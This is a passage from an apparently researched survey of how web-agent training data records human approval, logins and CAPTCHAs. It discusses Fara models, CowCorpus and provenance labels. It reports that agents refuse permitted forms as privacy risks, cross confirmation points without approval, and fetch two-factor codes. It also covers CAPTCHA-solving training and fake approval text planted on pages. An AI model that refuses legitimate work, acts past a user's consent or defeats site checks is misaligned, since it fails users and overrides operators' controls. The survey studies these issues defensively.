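Pham-Dinh and colleagues ran the full benchmark twice and excluded a site if at least half of its runs ended with the agent reporting a CAPTCHA, an access denial or something similar. They ignored CAPTCHAs on login and sign-up pages, because a task might not need an account. The nine excluded sites, including Google Shopping, Target and Drugs.com, accounted for 20 tasks, so 280 remained. The agent reported a block in only 5 of the 560 runs on the remaining sites.

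The researchers state that they never solve CAPTCHAs or bypass bot checks. But their browser identified itself as ordinary desktop Chrome, so its label did not show that an agent was visiting. The rule against solving CAPTCHAs is clear, but it doesn't cover how openly an agent should identify itself.

Let *s* be an agent's score on the 280 remaining tasks and *k* the number of removed tasks it would have completed. Its score on all 300 is

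*S* = (280*s* + *k*) / 300.

If all the removed tasks count as failures, *k* is zero and every score falls by one fifteenth. The table applies this to four versions of an agent built on the same small model, Qwen3.5-4B.

| Version | Score on 280 tasks | Score on 300, removed tasks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 17.9% | 16.7% |
| Model with a planner | 21.8% | 20.3% |
| Planner with one trained model for each type of skill | 26.1% | 24.3% |
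| Planner with one trained model for all skills | 33.9% | 31.7% |

Counting every removed task as a failure slightly understates an agent's success rate. Pham-Dinh and colleagues also ran the third version on all 300 tasks, and it scored 25.7%, which means it completed about four of the 20 they later removed. Their rule drops a whole site even if some runs get through. On Drugs.com, for example, 9 of 16 runs reported a block.

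The adjustment reduces every score by the same proportion, so it cannot change the ranking within the table. It matters when one team reports results on 280 tasks and another on 300. An agent with 33% on the full set would appear to trail the best version above, but would be ahead if both teams counted blocked tasks as failures.

The gap was larger on WebVoyager, another benchmark of live websites. The version with separate skill models scored 69.2% on the 536 tasks the team kept and 60.3% on the original 643. Blocking explains only part of that difference, because 43 of the 107 removed tasks were on a site that blocked the agents, the Cambridge Dictionary, and the rest were impossible or had outdated wording.

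Someone comparing two models has good reason to leave out sites that neither can reach, but someone deciding whether to rely on an agent for shopping needs to know that it cannot get into Target. Publishing scores with and without the blocked sites, along with a list of those sites, would serve both readers.

### One sign-in for many runs

A person can also log in and then let the automation take over. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) did this in *FORGETMENOT* to audit what five commercial AI assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude, remember about their users. They were not collecting training data, but a demonstration pipeline could work the same way.

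The researchers opened accounts for invented people. Their software gave a researcher 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes, to sign in by hand and complete any CAPTCHA and second factor. They added this step to avoid lockouts like those they had met during setup. The software then reused the saved session cookies to open chats, send messages and record the replies unattended. It collected about 3,800 conversations in roughly 400 hours of running time during June and July 2026.

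This arrangement settles the account holder's permission, because the researchers controlled the accounts and used invented personal details. The site's permission remains in doubt, as it does when a library patron solves the puzzle and hands the browser back to the agent, but here a single sign-in can cover many hours of automated use. A manual login is also not enough for every service. Jarin and colleagues left out the assistant Grok because its bot detection prevented reliable automated interaction.

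Manual login suits a project with a few services better than one with hundreds, because a person has to log in again each time a session expires. The saved cookies also need protection, because a pipeline that stores them next to its traces could accidentally release them with the training data.

### Building copies of gated sites

Developers can avoid other people's login pages by building their own versions of the websites. For Fara-1.5, Microsoft's team built six: email, a calendar, media streaming, machine-learning experiment management, marketplaces and scheduling. They first recorded people using the kind of site they wanted to copy. An AI coding agent then used the recordings to write the visible pages, the server software and a database filled with an invented user's data. People reviewed the result and had the agent correct it, typically three to five times.

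In a copy of a website, an agent can send an email or complete a purchase without affecting anyone. Both are critical points, steps at which an agent should stop for the user. The developers judge success by comparing the database before and after each run, and then they reset it. In a copy of a library's website, they could check that the agent had renewed the right loan and changed nothing else, which a screenshot might not show.

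Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, automated more of the process and copied 149 websites from screenshots. They cite blocking by CAPTCHAs and Cloudflare as one reason for not training on the originals. Each copy took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average, including debugging and writing tasks, or about $540 for the whole set. When four graduate students tested a sample, login worked in 95% of cases and account creation in 94%, compared with 81% for search. A login page may be easier to copy because the copy only has to check a password against a database, without the fraud detection behind a real one.

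Training on such copies improved two small models on a short version of the WebArena practice sites. One model's score rose from 7.9% to 13.9%, and the other's rose by 9.1 percentage points. Both remained far from reliable, but the test websites were not in the training set, so some of what the models learned carried over to new sites. The 9-billion-parameter version of Fara-1.5 scored 63.4% on Online-Mind2Web, compared with 34.1% for Fara-7B, but this gain is harder to interpret because the team had also replaced the models that produced and checked the traces.

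Chae and colleagues found that agents improved as the number of copied sites grew. Awadallah and colleagues argue that shallow copies add little, however many traces they yield, and focus on a few sites with realistic data. Both could be right, since a pipeline might benefit from more sites and from better ones.

An agent trained on copied websites could also learn to fetch two-factor codes without the user's approval. In the 65 practice websites of *Back to Basics*, these codes arrive in a simulated mailbox in the same environment, so an agent could learn to treat fetching them as an ordinary part of logging in. Developers could avoid this by making some codes available only from a simulated user.

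A copy is also unlikely to reproduce a hidden risk score or a false "wrong password" message. The agent learns how a login page looks and works, but not how a real site responds to a visitor it flags as suspicious.

Microsoft's team still uses live websites for tasks that need no account. During these tasks, a model reads each question the agent asks its simulated user. If an answer could lead to a real login, registration, purchase or similar step, the pipeline stops the run and discards it. This protects the websites, but it also discards runs in which the agent reaches an unexpected login page and correctly asks what to do. The pipeline therefore has to supply examples of that behaviour from elsewhere.

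### Recording people at work

The barriers largely disappear if people demonstrate tasks on their own computers, where they are already signed in and can answer any check themselves. For *OPENCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 22,625 tasks this way, covering more than 140 applications and 190 websites. Annotators installed a program that recorded the screen, the mouse and keyboard, and the accessibility tree in the background. Software then reduced each recording to a sequence of screenshots and actions, averaging 18.6 steps.

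Recordings of demonstrations can capture private information along with the task. A keyboard recorder receives the characters of a password even though the screen shows only dots. The OpenCUA software merges consecutive key presses into a single text entry, so a password typed during a demonstration would be readable in the trace unless someone removed it. Screenshots may also show private messages, account numbers or a code sent by text message.

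Wang and colleagues describe their privacy protection as having several layers. Every annotator signed a consent form and could review and edit a recording before submitting it. Annotators could therefore delete a password, provided they noticed it among thousands of recorded inputs. It is safer not to record password fields, or to have annotators log in before the recording starts. An annotator's consent to share their own inbox also doesn't cover the people who wrote to them.

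A recording of an account holder is also a poor model of how an agent should behave. A patron who accepts new borrowing rules on their own computer has the right to do so and no reason to ask anyone first, but an agent that copies the click may not have that right. The trace that the model is trained to imitate contains only the rules followed by a click on "accept". OpenCUA's list of actions includes clicking, typing, waiting and ending the task, but none for asking the user a question.

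### Whether to train on CAPTCHAs

Some developers, including Ant Group's Venus Team in *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026), train their agents on synthetic CAPTCHAs. This training doesn't involve anyone's website, so the disagreement is about the purpose of teaching agents to solve CAPTCHAs.

The Venus Team gives two main reasons for training agents to solve CAPTCHAs. To complete tasks by itself, an agent has to handle the CAPTCHAs it meets during logins and registrations. Human-verification steps also interrupt the collection of traces and keep the pipeline from reaching the pages behind them. The team adds that the puzzles make good exercises because a program can generate them along with the right answers.

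Other researchers reject using this skill on real sites. Pham-Dinh and colleagues accepted a smaller benchmark rather than solve CAPTCHAs, and the *AgentHeal* benchmark counts solving one as a violation. Neither position rules out training on synthetic puzzles, which a developer could reasonably use to teach an agent to recognise a CAPTCHA and stop.

The argument from data collection is the weakest of the three. A user with a task has a personal stake in getting past the check, but a data pipeline serves only the developer's need for more traces, and the site's operator has signalled that automated visitors are unwelcome. Developers can already get some of that data through copies of sites and manual logins. The argument from autonomy is stronger, because taking over from the agent is inconvenient and some people cannot solve the puzzles themselves. But it assumes that the user's wish to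 finish the task is enough to justify getting past the check, when only the site's operator can waive it. The exercises could probably train the same precision in clicking and dragging with puzzles that do not imitate human checks.

An agent that was never trained on CAPTCHAs might still solve them, because general improvements in vision and reasoning may give it the skill. A developer who does train an agent on CAPTCHAs has an extra duty to show that it stops at real ones.

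## How human approval is written into training traces

To learn to ask for permission, an agent needs traces that contain a question, an answer and the agent's next step. Recordings of people at work lack the question. Microsoft's earlier Fara pipeline mostly ended a trace at the point where the agent needed permission. In the later pipeline, a user simulator (a model that plays the user) answers so that the trace can continue.

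### Fara-7B's stop flag

The pipeline for Fara-7B, released in November 2025, used two models on each task. The WebSurfer operated the browser, while the Orchestrator planned the task and supervised every action. The pipeline checked for critical points, which Awadallah and colleagues defined as binding transactions or agreements that require the user's permission. An agent reaches one when it is about to send an email or otherwise communicate as a person would, do something that is hard to reverse, or use personal information, such as login credentials, to complete a transaction. The model card explicitly includes signing into accounts.

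At every step, the Orchestrator used the action history and the two latest screenshots to fill in a ledger with five fields. At the library's login page, the ledger might look like this.

| Field | What it records | At the library's login page |
|---|---|---|
| is_at_critical_point | Whether the agent is about to disclose personal information or do something irreversible | Yes |
| is_satisfied | Whether the task appears complete | No, the loan is still due |
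| last_action_successful | Whether the last action had the intended result | Yes, the login page opened |
| is_in_loop | Whether the agent is repeating itself without progress | No |
| next_steps | The next instruction for the WebSurfer | Stop, because the patron has to sign in |

Let *c* be true at a critical point and *s* be true when the task appears complete. The run stopped whenever

*c* ∨ *s*,

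that is, whenever at least one of them was true. If both were false, the run continued even if the WebSurfer had tried to stop. The critical-point flag overruled every other signal, so it ended a run even when the task was unfinished and the WebSurfer was ready to go on.

To end a run, the pipeline disabled every action except stopping, so that the WebSurfer would write its own explanation for the stop. That explanation became part of the training data. In one published trace, the task is to buy GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. The agent finds the price, clicks the free trial and reaches a sign-in page. In its fifth and last step, it reasons that the user has to sign in and stops.

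Traces like this contain no example of what to do after the user agrees. Awadallah and colleagues acknowledge that they had no training data on behaviour beyond critical points and that Fara-7B might not behave as expected there. Their pipeline included an optional user simulator that could reply at a critical point and let the run resume, but they used it in only a small fraction of the training traces. Fara-7B also had no action for asking a question and could only end the task and hand back control.

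In a safety test on copies of popular websites, Fara-7B stopped before the critical point in 19 of 23 tasks. In the other four, it marked emails as read (twice), liked a post and published a post. The user had requested all four actions but had not confirmed them. Neither this test nor OpenAI's test of confirmations in Operator penalised needless stops.

Needless stops were a problem. When Awadallah and colleagues later tested the agent on online forms, it completed none of them, although it had permission to submit them and all the necessary information. It refused nearly every form as a privacy risk, even with new instructions on handling critical points.

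### Fara-1.5's simulator and gate

Fara-1.5, from June 2026, has 17 actions, including "ask_user_question", which pauses the run so that the user can authorise a step, supply missing information or change the plan. In the pipeline that produces its training traces, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 attempts each task and a user simulator answers the agent's questions. The simulator can also respond to a finished task with a follow-up request, which produces longer conversations.

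On live websites, the model described earlier screens the agent's questions before the simulator answers. Awadallah and colleagues call this model a gate, and it blocks questions that could lead to any of nine kinds of action:

- registering an account
- logging in to a real account
- completing a real purchase
- sending a real message
- posting publicly
- changing a subscription
- altering real data
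- disclosing identity-level personal information
- taking the final step of a booking

The simulator may answer only harmless questions about filtering, sorting or preferences, such as which library branch to search.

The pipeline stores each gate decision and its reasoning alongside the trace, so developers can check whether the gate is too strict or too lenient. They could not do this if a blocked question looked like any other failed run.

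The gate reacts only to questions, so it would not catch an agent that opened an account without asking. The developers also forbid the agent from taking irreversible actions on live sites. A verifier later rejects traces that break the rules on permission, but this does not close any account the agent has already opened.

The gate blocks these questions on ordinary live sites, so some examples of approval come from the sandboxed copies of websites described earlier. Many others come from a dataset based on 133 forms from Tally, an online form service, which the agent fills in with invented people's details. The dataset has 8,505 verified traces with an average of 27.3 steps, and the agent asks at least one question in 71% of them.

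### The eight cases

Awadallah and colleagues decide when the agent should have asked the user by sorting tasks into eight cases, based on whether the user has permitted the irreversible step, fully specified the task and supplied the required personal data.

| Permission given? | Task fully specified? | Personal data supplied? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Ask for the missing details, then for permission to submit |
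| No | Yes | No | Ask for the personal data, then for permission |
| No | No | Yes | Ask for the missing task details, then for permission |
| No | Yes | Yes | Fill in the form, then ask for permission |
| Yes | No | No | Ask for the missing details, then submit |
| Yes | Yes | No | Fill in the form and submit, asking only if a required personal detail is missing |
| Yes | No | Yes | Ask for the missing task details, then submit |
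| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fill in the form and submit without asking |

The whole table follows from two independent rules. The agent asks for information if a required detail is missing, and it asks for permission if the user has not already given it. Providing a name and email address does not give the agent permission to submit a form. If a patron says "submit it" without choosing a required date, the agent still has to ask for one.

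A model classifies each task from the opening request and from screenshots, which show the fields a form requires. The verifier then checks whether the agent behaved as expected at each critical point and rejects any trace in which the agent continued past one without approval. Traces must also pass separate checks for correctness and efficiency.

The classification covers logins less clearly than forms. Microsoft's *Fara1.5-9B* model card lists missing information, ambiguous instructions and irreversible actions as critical points. Microsoft Research says it "recalibrated" them to avoid blocking routine work, and it promotes smoother login flows. A login with a password the user has already supplied may not fit any of these categories, since the user can sign out again. Fara-1.5 therefore may not ask for approval before every login.

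There is also no column for the site's permission, so a trace in which the simulator approved solving a CAPTCHA would teach the agent to rely on that approval when it needs the site's permission.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the judge that Fara-1.5's pipeline uses to check correctness on live websites. The paper treats CAPTCHAs and login walls as obstacles in the environment. If an agent clearly reports one and tries nothing else, the judge labels the outcome a failure because the agent did not reach the goal, but if the agent finds the right answer through another source, the outcome is a success. Stopping at a critical point counts as a success if the agent lacked permission to continue and as a failure if it had permission. The Fara-1.5 pipeline selects live-web traces by a score for the agent's process instead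 of this outcome label, so an honest report of a CAPTCHA does not necessarily disqualify a trace.

### One sign-up in three traces

Suppose a library offers a bookbinding workshop on two Saturdays. The sign-up form requires a date, a name and an email address. The traces below illustrate three of the eight cases. In a real training trace of this kind, even the "user" is invented, because the pipeline generates the opening request.

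**No permission, but the task and personal data are complete**

| Turn | Source | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | Requests a place on the first Saturday and gives a name and email address |
| 2 | Agent | Fills in the form |
| 3 | Agent | Asks whether to submit it |
| 4 | Simulator | Approves the submission |
| 5 | Agent | Submits the form |

**Permission and personal data, but no date**

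| Turn | Source | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | Requests a place, gives a name and email address, and allows the agent to submit the form |
| 2 | Agent | Fills in the name and email address |
| 3 | Agent | Asks which Saturday to choose |
| 4 | Simulator | Chooses the second Saturday |
| 5 | Agent | Selects that date and submits the form |

**Everything supplied**

| Turn | Source | What happens |
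|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | Requests a place on the first Saturday, gives a name and email address, and allows the agent to submit the form |
| 2 | Agent | Fills in the form |
| 3 | Agent | Submits the form |

The final click is the same in all three traces, but permission for it comes from the simulator in turn 4 of the first trace and from the opening request in the other two. The simulator also has a turn in the second trace, but it only supplies a date, so a reviewer who counted every simulator turn as an approval would misread that trace. If the simulator had refused in the first trace, the agent should have completed the form and left it unsent.

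### What the model learns from these turns

Awadallah and colleagues turn each step of a trace into a training example. The model receives the earlier messages, thoughts and actions, along with the three most recent screenshots, and learns to predict the agent's thoughts and actions. If *r* is a thought, *a* an action and *h* everything that came before them, training reduces

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*r*, *a* | *h*),

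summed over the three most recent steps. The simulator's answer appears only in *h*. The model therefore does not learn to write approvals, but learns which action should follow one.

In the first trace, the model learns to ask when the form is complete but the user has not given permission, and to submit after the simulator agrees. The third trace teaches it not to ask when the user has already settled everything. The model needs both examples because training only on the first could produce an agent that asks for permission it already has.

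Training on the Tally traces clearly improved form completion. A model trained on them completed about 80% of the forms in the test where Fara-7B completed none. But every user in that test had given permission and all the necessary information, so the model didn't need to ask for anything. The result shows that the model had learned to submit forms, but gives little evidence of whether it would wait for permission when the user had not given it.

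The training traces may contain too few refusals. Awadallah and colleagues describe the simulator as supplying personal information, preferences or approval when the agent asks. If it rarely refuses approval, the model sees few examples of leaving a completed form unsent, and may learn to treat asking as a routine step before submitting. A developer could check by counting the refusals in the accepted traces.

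### What the fixed reply means for the scores

Awadallah and colleagues evaluate Fara-1.5 on live websites without a user present. The evaluation software answers every question from the agent with the same instruction to continue without making up information or crossing a critical point. If the agent asked whether to submit the workshop form, it would therefore never get approval.

Fara-1.5's headline scores on Online-Mind2Web and similar benchmarks therefore measure how far it gets without a user's help, not how well it chooses its questions or acts on the answers. A needless question uses little more than one of the agent's 100 permitted steps. On Microsoft's own WebTailBench v1.5, the judge gives no credit for asking the user but counts a proper stop at a critical point as a success. That is fairer than the original version, which penalised agents for stopping at a customer-details page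 even when they would have had to invent personal data to continue.

The fixed reply also makes the safety figures harder to interpret. The table shows the share of analysed traces in which a judge found the agent had crossed a critical point without permission.

| Benchmark | Fara-1.5, 4B | Fara-1.5, 9B | Fara-1.5, 27B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 1.3% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
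| WebTailBench | 3.0% | 2.8% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

These rates are low, but Fara-1.5 received a reminder not to cross a critical point each time it asked a question, whereas a real user would normally just answer. GPT-5.4 received no reminders, because Awadallah and colleagues removed the question action for agents not trained to use it, so the columns are not directly comparable. Many tasks on these benchmarks may also never reach a critical point, which would keep the rates low for any agent.

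Awadallah and colleagues also repeated the earlier Fara-7B test of critical points and found that all three sizes of Fara-1.5 stopped about as often. This is more direct evidence of restraint, though it doesn't show how the agents respond to a refusal. A better test would give the same agent a yes, a no and an unclear answer to the same question, then compare its next actions.

### Human interventions in CowCorpus

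People, rather than a simulator, can supply these turns. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people working with an agent in their own browsers. Each person completed ten standard tasks and ten of their own choosing, producing a dataset of 400 traces called CowCorpus. The agent, a browser extension running GPT-4o, highlighted each proposed action before carrying it out, and the person could let it proceed, pause it or take over.

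For every step, the software recorded the action, the time, a snapshot of the page and whether the agent or the person had acted. Participants could review their logs and decide whether to share them. Guo and colleagues count 2,748 agent steps and 1,476 human steps, which would put the human share at 35%. Their averages per task imply about 16%, so the actual share is unclear.

People intervened to correct mistakes, add preferences they had left out of the request, and help with pages that were difficult for the agent, including CAPTCHAs. Some took over before anything had gone wrong, to prevent a mistake they could not undo. A simulator that waits for the agent to ask a question cannot produce these preventive interventions.

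Guo and colleagues grouped the participants into four styles:

- Takeover users seldom intervened, but when they did, they usually finished the task themselves.
- Hands-on users intervened often and regularly passed control back and forth.
- Hands-off users rarely intervened at all.
- Collaborative users made short interventions and then returned control to the agent.

These groups may not represent users in general, because there were only 20 participants, all aged between 20 and 30. But they show how much a single simulated personality could leave out.

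The researchers then trained models to predict when a person would intervene. The test set contained 251 steps, 37 of them interventions. The best model identified 8 of the 37 and raised 8 false alarms. Its accuracy was 85.3%, the same as always predicting that nobody would intervene. People rated an agent that used such predictions 36.8% higher on average than the original, but only 16 people took part. Because the best model missed most interventions, an agent could not safely rely on its predictions to decide when it needed permission.

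CowCorpus provides better evidence of human behaviour than a simulated trace, but it does not record consent in every case. A participant who lets the agent click "accept" may have approved the terms or may not have noticed the button. The prediction task treats both as steps where the agent should continue. An agent trained on such data could learn to treat an inattentive person's silence as permission. Asking the user explicitly and recording the answer would avoid this, but would take more of the user's time.

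### Searching for sensitive screens

*GUI agent* (Nayak, Nazeer and colleagues at Huawei, 2026) describes an "explorer" model that starts from one demonstrated task and invents others likely to lead to user-sensitive screens, such as those for authentication, personal data, account management, purchases, and privacy or location access. The researchers aim to build a dataset that could help agents learn when to hand control to the user.

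The explorer proposes a task with a description of each screen and a label for any that is sensitive. Software removes tasks that are too similar to earlier ones, and a separate agent tries the rest on an emulated Android phone. The explorer then trains on the results, with a reward of

*R* = *q* × (*d* + *k*),

where *q* measures the novelty of the task, *d* the novelty of its steps and *k* the novelty of its screen categories, with extra weight for sensitive ones.

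In three rounds of training, the explorer found few new tasks after 160, 100 and 70 queries. Nayak and colleagues interpret this as evidence that it was covering the available tasks. But it may have stopped producing new tasks before it had found every sensitive screen. Comparing its tasks with a list compiled by people who know the app would help distinguish the two explanations.

The explorer identifies places where an agent may need a person, but the runs don't include a person's answer. The agent on the emulated phone even goes on to modify sensitive data. To turn these runs into training examples about permission, a developer would have to stop them at the sensitive screens and add a question, an answer and a suitable next step.

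| | Fara-1.5's form traces | CowCorpus | Huawei's explorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the human turn | A model | 20 people | None |
| What the data records | Questions, answers and the agent's next step | Which steps the person took | Screens that may require a person |
| Size | 8,505 traces based on 133 forms | 400 traces | 160, 100 and 70 queries in three rounds |
| Main gap | No real person decides | Silence may not mean approval | Nobody gives or refuses permission |

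### Is a simulated yes good enough?

When an approval is simulated, no real person has consented. If the simulator accepts a library's new borrowing rules, for example, no patron has agreed to them. This does no harm in a sandboxed copy of the library's website, where the approval only teaches the agent what to do when a real user says yes. On a live site, a simulated approval would give the agent no authority, so the gate is necessary.

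An agent can learn the wrong lesson from simulated approvals that are too easy to obtain. In the form-filling pipeline, GPT-5.4 plays both the agent and the user, so the simulated user may understand questions that would confuse a person. It also replies every time, as does the scripted user in OS-MAP. Adding refusals, delays and unclear answers would give the agent some practice handling them. Recordings of real people could help developers decide how often each should occur.

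### Approval text on a web page

A deceptive page can falsely state that the user has already agreed to something. In a trace, a real approval appears in the conversation and the fake one appears in a screenshot, but the model receives both as input. If every approval in its training data was genuine, the model may never have had to check where one came from.

Fara-1.5's limited memory could make this worse, because the model keeps all its earlier thoughts and actions but only the three latest screenshots. If it reads the fake message and writes in its thoughts that the patron has agreed, the screenshot will be gone a few steps later, but the thought will remain, with nothing to show that the claim came from the page. The same could happen if the agent saved the claim using its action for memorising facts.

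Safety tests offer some reassurance. Awadallah and colleagues exposed Fara-7B to 13 tasks involving phishing and similar traps. It avoided harmful behaviour in nine, and the browser's sandbox stopped the harmful links it followed in the other four. Awadallah and colleagues also report that Fara-1.5 remains robust to instructions planted on web pages, but they give no success rate. Neither result shows how the models handle fake approvals specifically. Developers could train for this with traces in which a page displays a fake approval and the agent still asks the user.

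### Labelling who approved

A trace that labels the simulator's reply only as "user" makes it look like a person's decision. This format may be right for training, since the model should respond to a real user as it did to the simulated one, but it makes a poor permanent record. Someone who later audits the data, or combines it with recordings of real people, could not tell which approvals came from a person. The fixed reply in an evaluation creates the same problem, because software wrote it but it appears as the user's turn.

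Developers can keep a provenance label, a record of where a turn came from, alongside the text the model reads. For the approval in the first workshop trace, the label might contain the following.

| Field | Entry | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Source | User simulator | Treating a model's answer as a person's |
| Channel | Reply to the agent's question | Treating text on a page as the user's answer |
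| Request | Submit the workshop form | Using the approval for a different action |
| Scope | This form, once | Treating it as standing permission |
| Setting | Practice form with invented details | Treating it as evidence of a real sign-up |

The pipeline should write these labels, because an agent that misreads a page could also mislabel the source. The model needs to distinguish the user's messages from page content, but it should probably not see the label "simulator", because it might learn to treat simulated approvals differently from real ones.

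CowCorpus shows that recording who acted at every step is practical. The information may also help models, since one model's accuracy at predicting interventions fell from 81.4% to 76.3% when Guo and colleagues removed the history of human actions from its input. But labelling an approval "human" still leaves out whether the person was the account holder, a paid annotator or someone else using the same computer.

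### Checks outside the model

Even perfectly labelled traces cannot guarantee that an agent will ask for approval at the right moment. Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* introduces an app in which Fara-1.5 handles browser tasks. Microsoft Research says the app runs browser sessions in a sandbox on the user's machine and lets users take control or approve critical actions such as logins and submissions. Including logins matters because Fara-1.5's own definition of a critical point may not always cover them.

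The sandbox protects the rest of the computer from the agent's mistakes, but not the accounts the agent is signed in to. If the agent changes the user's postal address at the library, the change takes effect even though the request came from inside a sandbox. An approval button outside the web page helps because text on the page cannot trigger it. The authority envelope described earlier goes further by having the site compare each approval with the user's task.

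An outside check must still recognise which actions need approval. If the app relied on Fara-1.5 to identify each critical point, it would miss any login the model missed. If the app detected form submissions itself, it would catch some of the model's mistakes, but it would also interrupt the user for harmless searches that use a form.

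## What the record of a live run shows

Suppose that three weeks after the renewal, the patron learns that new borrowing rules with higher fines were accepted on their library account. The patron may have clicked "accept" while logging in, or approved a prompt without reading it, or the agent may have accepted the rules by itself. The library's server would have received much the same click in each case, so only the operator's record of the run can show which happened.

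### A sample event record

An investigator needs to know which barrier appeared, whom the agent asked, what that person saw and answered, who performed the step and under which permission, and what happened next. The table gives these details for one login, event 14 in an invented run. The patron keeps the library password in a password manager, and the agent asks before using it. The harness, not the model, writes the record.

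| Question | Entry for event 14 |
|---|---|
| Which barrier appeared? | Password page at the library's address, 10:02:05 |
| Whom did the agent ask? | The patron, through their account with the operator |
| What did the patron see? | "Sign in with your saved library login and renew one book?", with the site's address |
| What did the patron answer? | Yes, at 10:02:31 |
| Who performed the step? | The password manager, at the agent's request |
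| Which credential did it use? | Vault entry 12, "library card" |
| Under which permission? | P7, which covers one login and one renewal |
| When does the permission expire? | 10:17:31 |
| What was the outcome? | The loans page opened for the patron's account |
| What did the agent do next? | Event 15, a click on "renew" |

The record gives the password's location in the vault and never contains the password itself. Even a hash, a short code computed from the password, could expose the password if it were stored in the record. If the library uses four-digit PINs, there are only 10,000 possibilities, and someone who obtained the record and knew the hashing method could hash each one until they found a match.

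The expiry time applies to the permission, because the library's session may last much longer. If *S* is the set of actions that P7 covers and *T* is its expiry time, an action *a* at time *t* has permission only if

*a* ∈ *S* and *t* ≤ *T*.

A click on "renew" at 10:03 passes this test. A click on "accept" at 10:04 fails because the borrowing rules are not in *S*, and a renewal at 10:20 fails because P7 has expired. The library would accept all three, so the harness has to run the test before each action.

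The link to event 15 lets an investigator trace an approval to its consequences. If the agent clicked to accept the borrowing rules, that click should have its own event. If that event listed P7 under "permission", it would show that the agent had used the patron's approval for something the patron hadn't approved.

The record of a CAPTCHA needs one more field, for the site's permission, because the patron cannot waive the check. If the operator looked for a library policy on agents and found none, the entry should be "none found", since a blank could mean that nobody looked. Refusals and timeouts should also be recorded as events, because a refusal would be the most important entry in the file if the agent went ahead anyway. The Fara-1.5 pipeline similarly stores the questions its gate blocks.

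### How the record differs by type of permission

The sample shows a confirmation. The same login would leave a different record if the patron had taken over the browser or given permission in advance.

| | Takeover | Confirmation | Standing permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the patron saw | The login page and a request to sign in | A question about this login | A settings page, perhaps weeks earlier |
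| Answer | The patron returns control or gives up | Yes or no | None for this login |
| Who performed the step | The patron | The password manager, for the agent | The password manager, for the agent |
| Credential | "Entered by the user" | Vault entry 12 | Vault entry 12 |
| Permission | The original task, since the patron logged in for it | P7 | The saved rule and the date the patron set it |
| Expiry | The end of the task | 10:17:31 | The rule's end date, or when the patron withdraws it |
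| Next action | The agent's first step after it regains control | The click on "renew" | The click on "renew" |

When an agent asks a user to confirm an action, the record needs everything the user saw, including any images. In one of OpenAI's examples from Operator, the agent said it had selected all the emails under a label and was about to delete them, then asked "Should I proceed?" It didn't say how many emails there were, but the screenshot beside the question showed two selected, so a text-only record would omit a detail the user might have relied on.

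The person who answers may also lack the information to answer well. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents for organisations, an agent can email a reviewer, who types "Yes" or "No". Microsoft says the email includes the agent's name, a link to its activity and a deadline, but warns that a reviewer who did not start the run probably cannot see the activity and so cannot properly verify the request. A "Yes" does not show whether the reviewer could open the link, so the record should also state what they had access to.

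When the agent acts on standing permission, the investigator has to find out which rule applied at the time. OpenAI says that in ChatGPT's cloud browser, a user's choice for an individual website overrides the default setting. Even if the patron's default is now "Always ask", the library may have been on the allowed list last month. The harness should copy the rule into the record when the agent uses it, because the patron may later change or delete the setting.

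### The gap during a takeover

The withdrawn ChatGPT agent took no screenshots while a user controlled the browser, which OpenAI said helped protect passwords. An investigator could therefore have a screenshot of the login page at 10:02, one of the loans page at 10:06 and nothing in between. The patron had full control of the account for those four minutes. If the new rules appeared straight after login, the patron could have accepted them, as could anyone else using the patron's computer. Because the record has a gap where a person exercised authority, neither the operator nor the patron can prove whether the patron clicked "accept".

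The library's own log probably wouldn't show whether the patron or the agent acted. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that the current cloud browser signs its requests and gives chatgpt.com as their source. During a takeover, the patron's clicks go through the same browser, so they presumably carry the same signature as the agent's.

One remedy is to keep recording but mask whatever the user types. Cloudflare's hosted browser does this when a developer turns recording on. Cloudflare's *Session recording* describes a log of page changes, mouse and keyboard events and navigation that software can use to replay the session. The replay hides the content of every input field by default, so an investigator could see that someone filled in the password field and later clicked "accept", but not the password itself.

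Masking every input field also hides the card number, so a login to a relative's account might look like a login to the patron's until the next page loaded. The loans page would still display the patron's name and borrowing history, because the masking applies only to input fields.

Cloudflare's recordings also leave out embedded frames from other websites. CAPTCHA services commonly load their puzzles in such frames, so the replay may be missing the human-verification check. The investigator would then need a separate record of it from the harness. Cloudflare also does not describe any label that distinguishes a person's clicks from the script's. *Browser Run adds Live View, Human in the Loop, and Session Recordings* (Cloudflare, 2026) describes the feature at launch, when a person took over by opening a link to the live session and a way for the agent to request help was planned but not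 yet available. A recording from that time could include a person's actions without marking where they began.

Recording may also capture passwords that a developer didn't intend to collect. AWS's *Session Recording and Replay* lists form interactions and network requests among the data its browser service captures, and it doesn't mention masking. A login form sends the password in a network request, so before recording a real takeover, a developer should log in with an invented password and search the recording for it.

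A second remedy is for the harness to record only when and on which page the patron took control, when they gave it back, and which account was then logged in. The record would then omit the password and everything the patron read. This is enough to establish that a login took place, but the harness would also have to log each form submission to capture the patron's acceptance of the rules. Logging the page address and the button's label for each submission, with no typed text, would supply most of the missing information with little loss of privacy.

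### Signed approval receipts

Both remedies leave the record in the operator's hands, and the operator may be a party to the dispute. A signed receipt would give the patron evidence that the operator could not alter unnoticed. The harness would write out the request *m*, including the action, the account and the expiry time. The patron's phone would display *m* and, if the patron agreed, sign it with a private key *k* that never leaves the phone:

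*σ* = Sign(*k*, *m*).

The operator would store the message *m* and its signature *σ*, and the patron would keep a copy. Changing "renew one book" to "accept the new rules" in the message would make the signature invalid, as with a signed web request.

A receipt proves that a particular device signed a particular request, but not that the patron read the request or unlocked the phone. The phone must also display the words it is signing. A standard passkey prompt usually names the website but not the transaction, so a patron who used one would have to trust the operator's screen for the transaction details.

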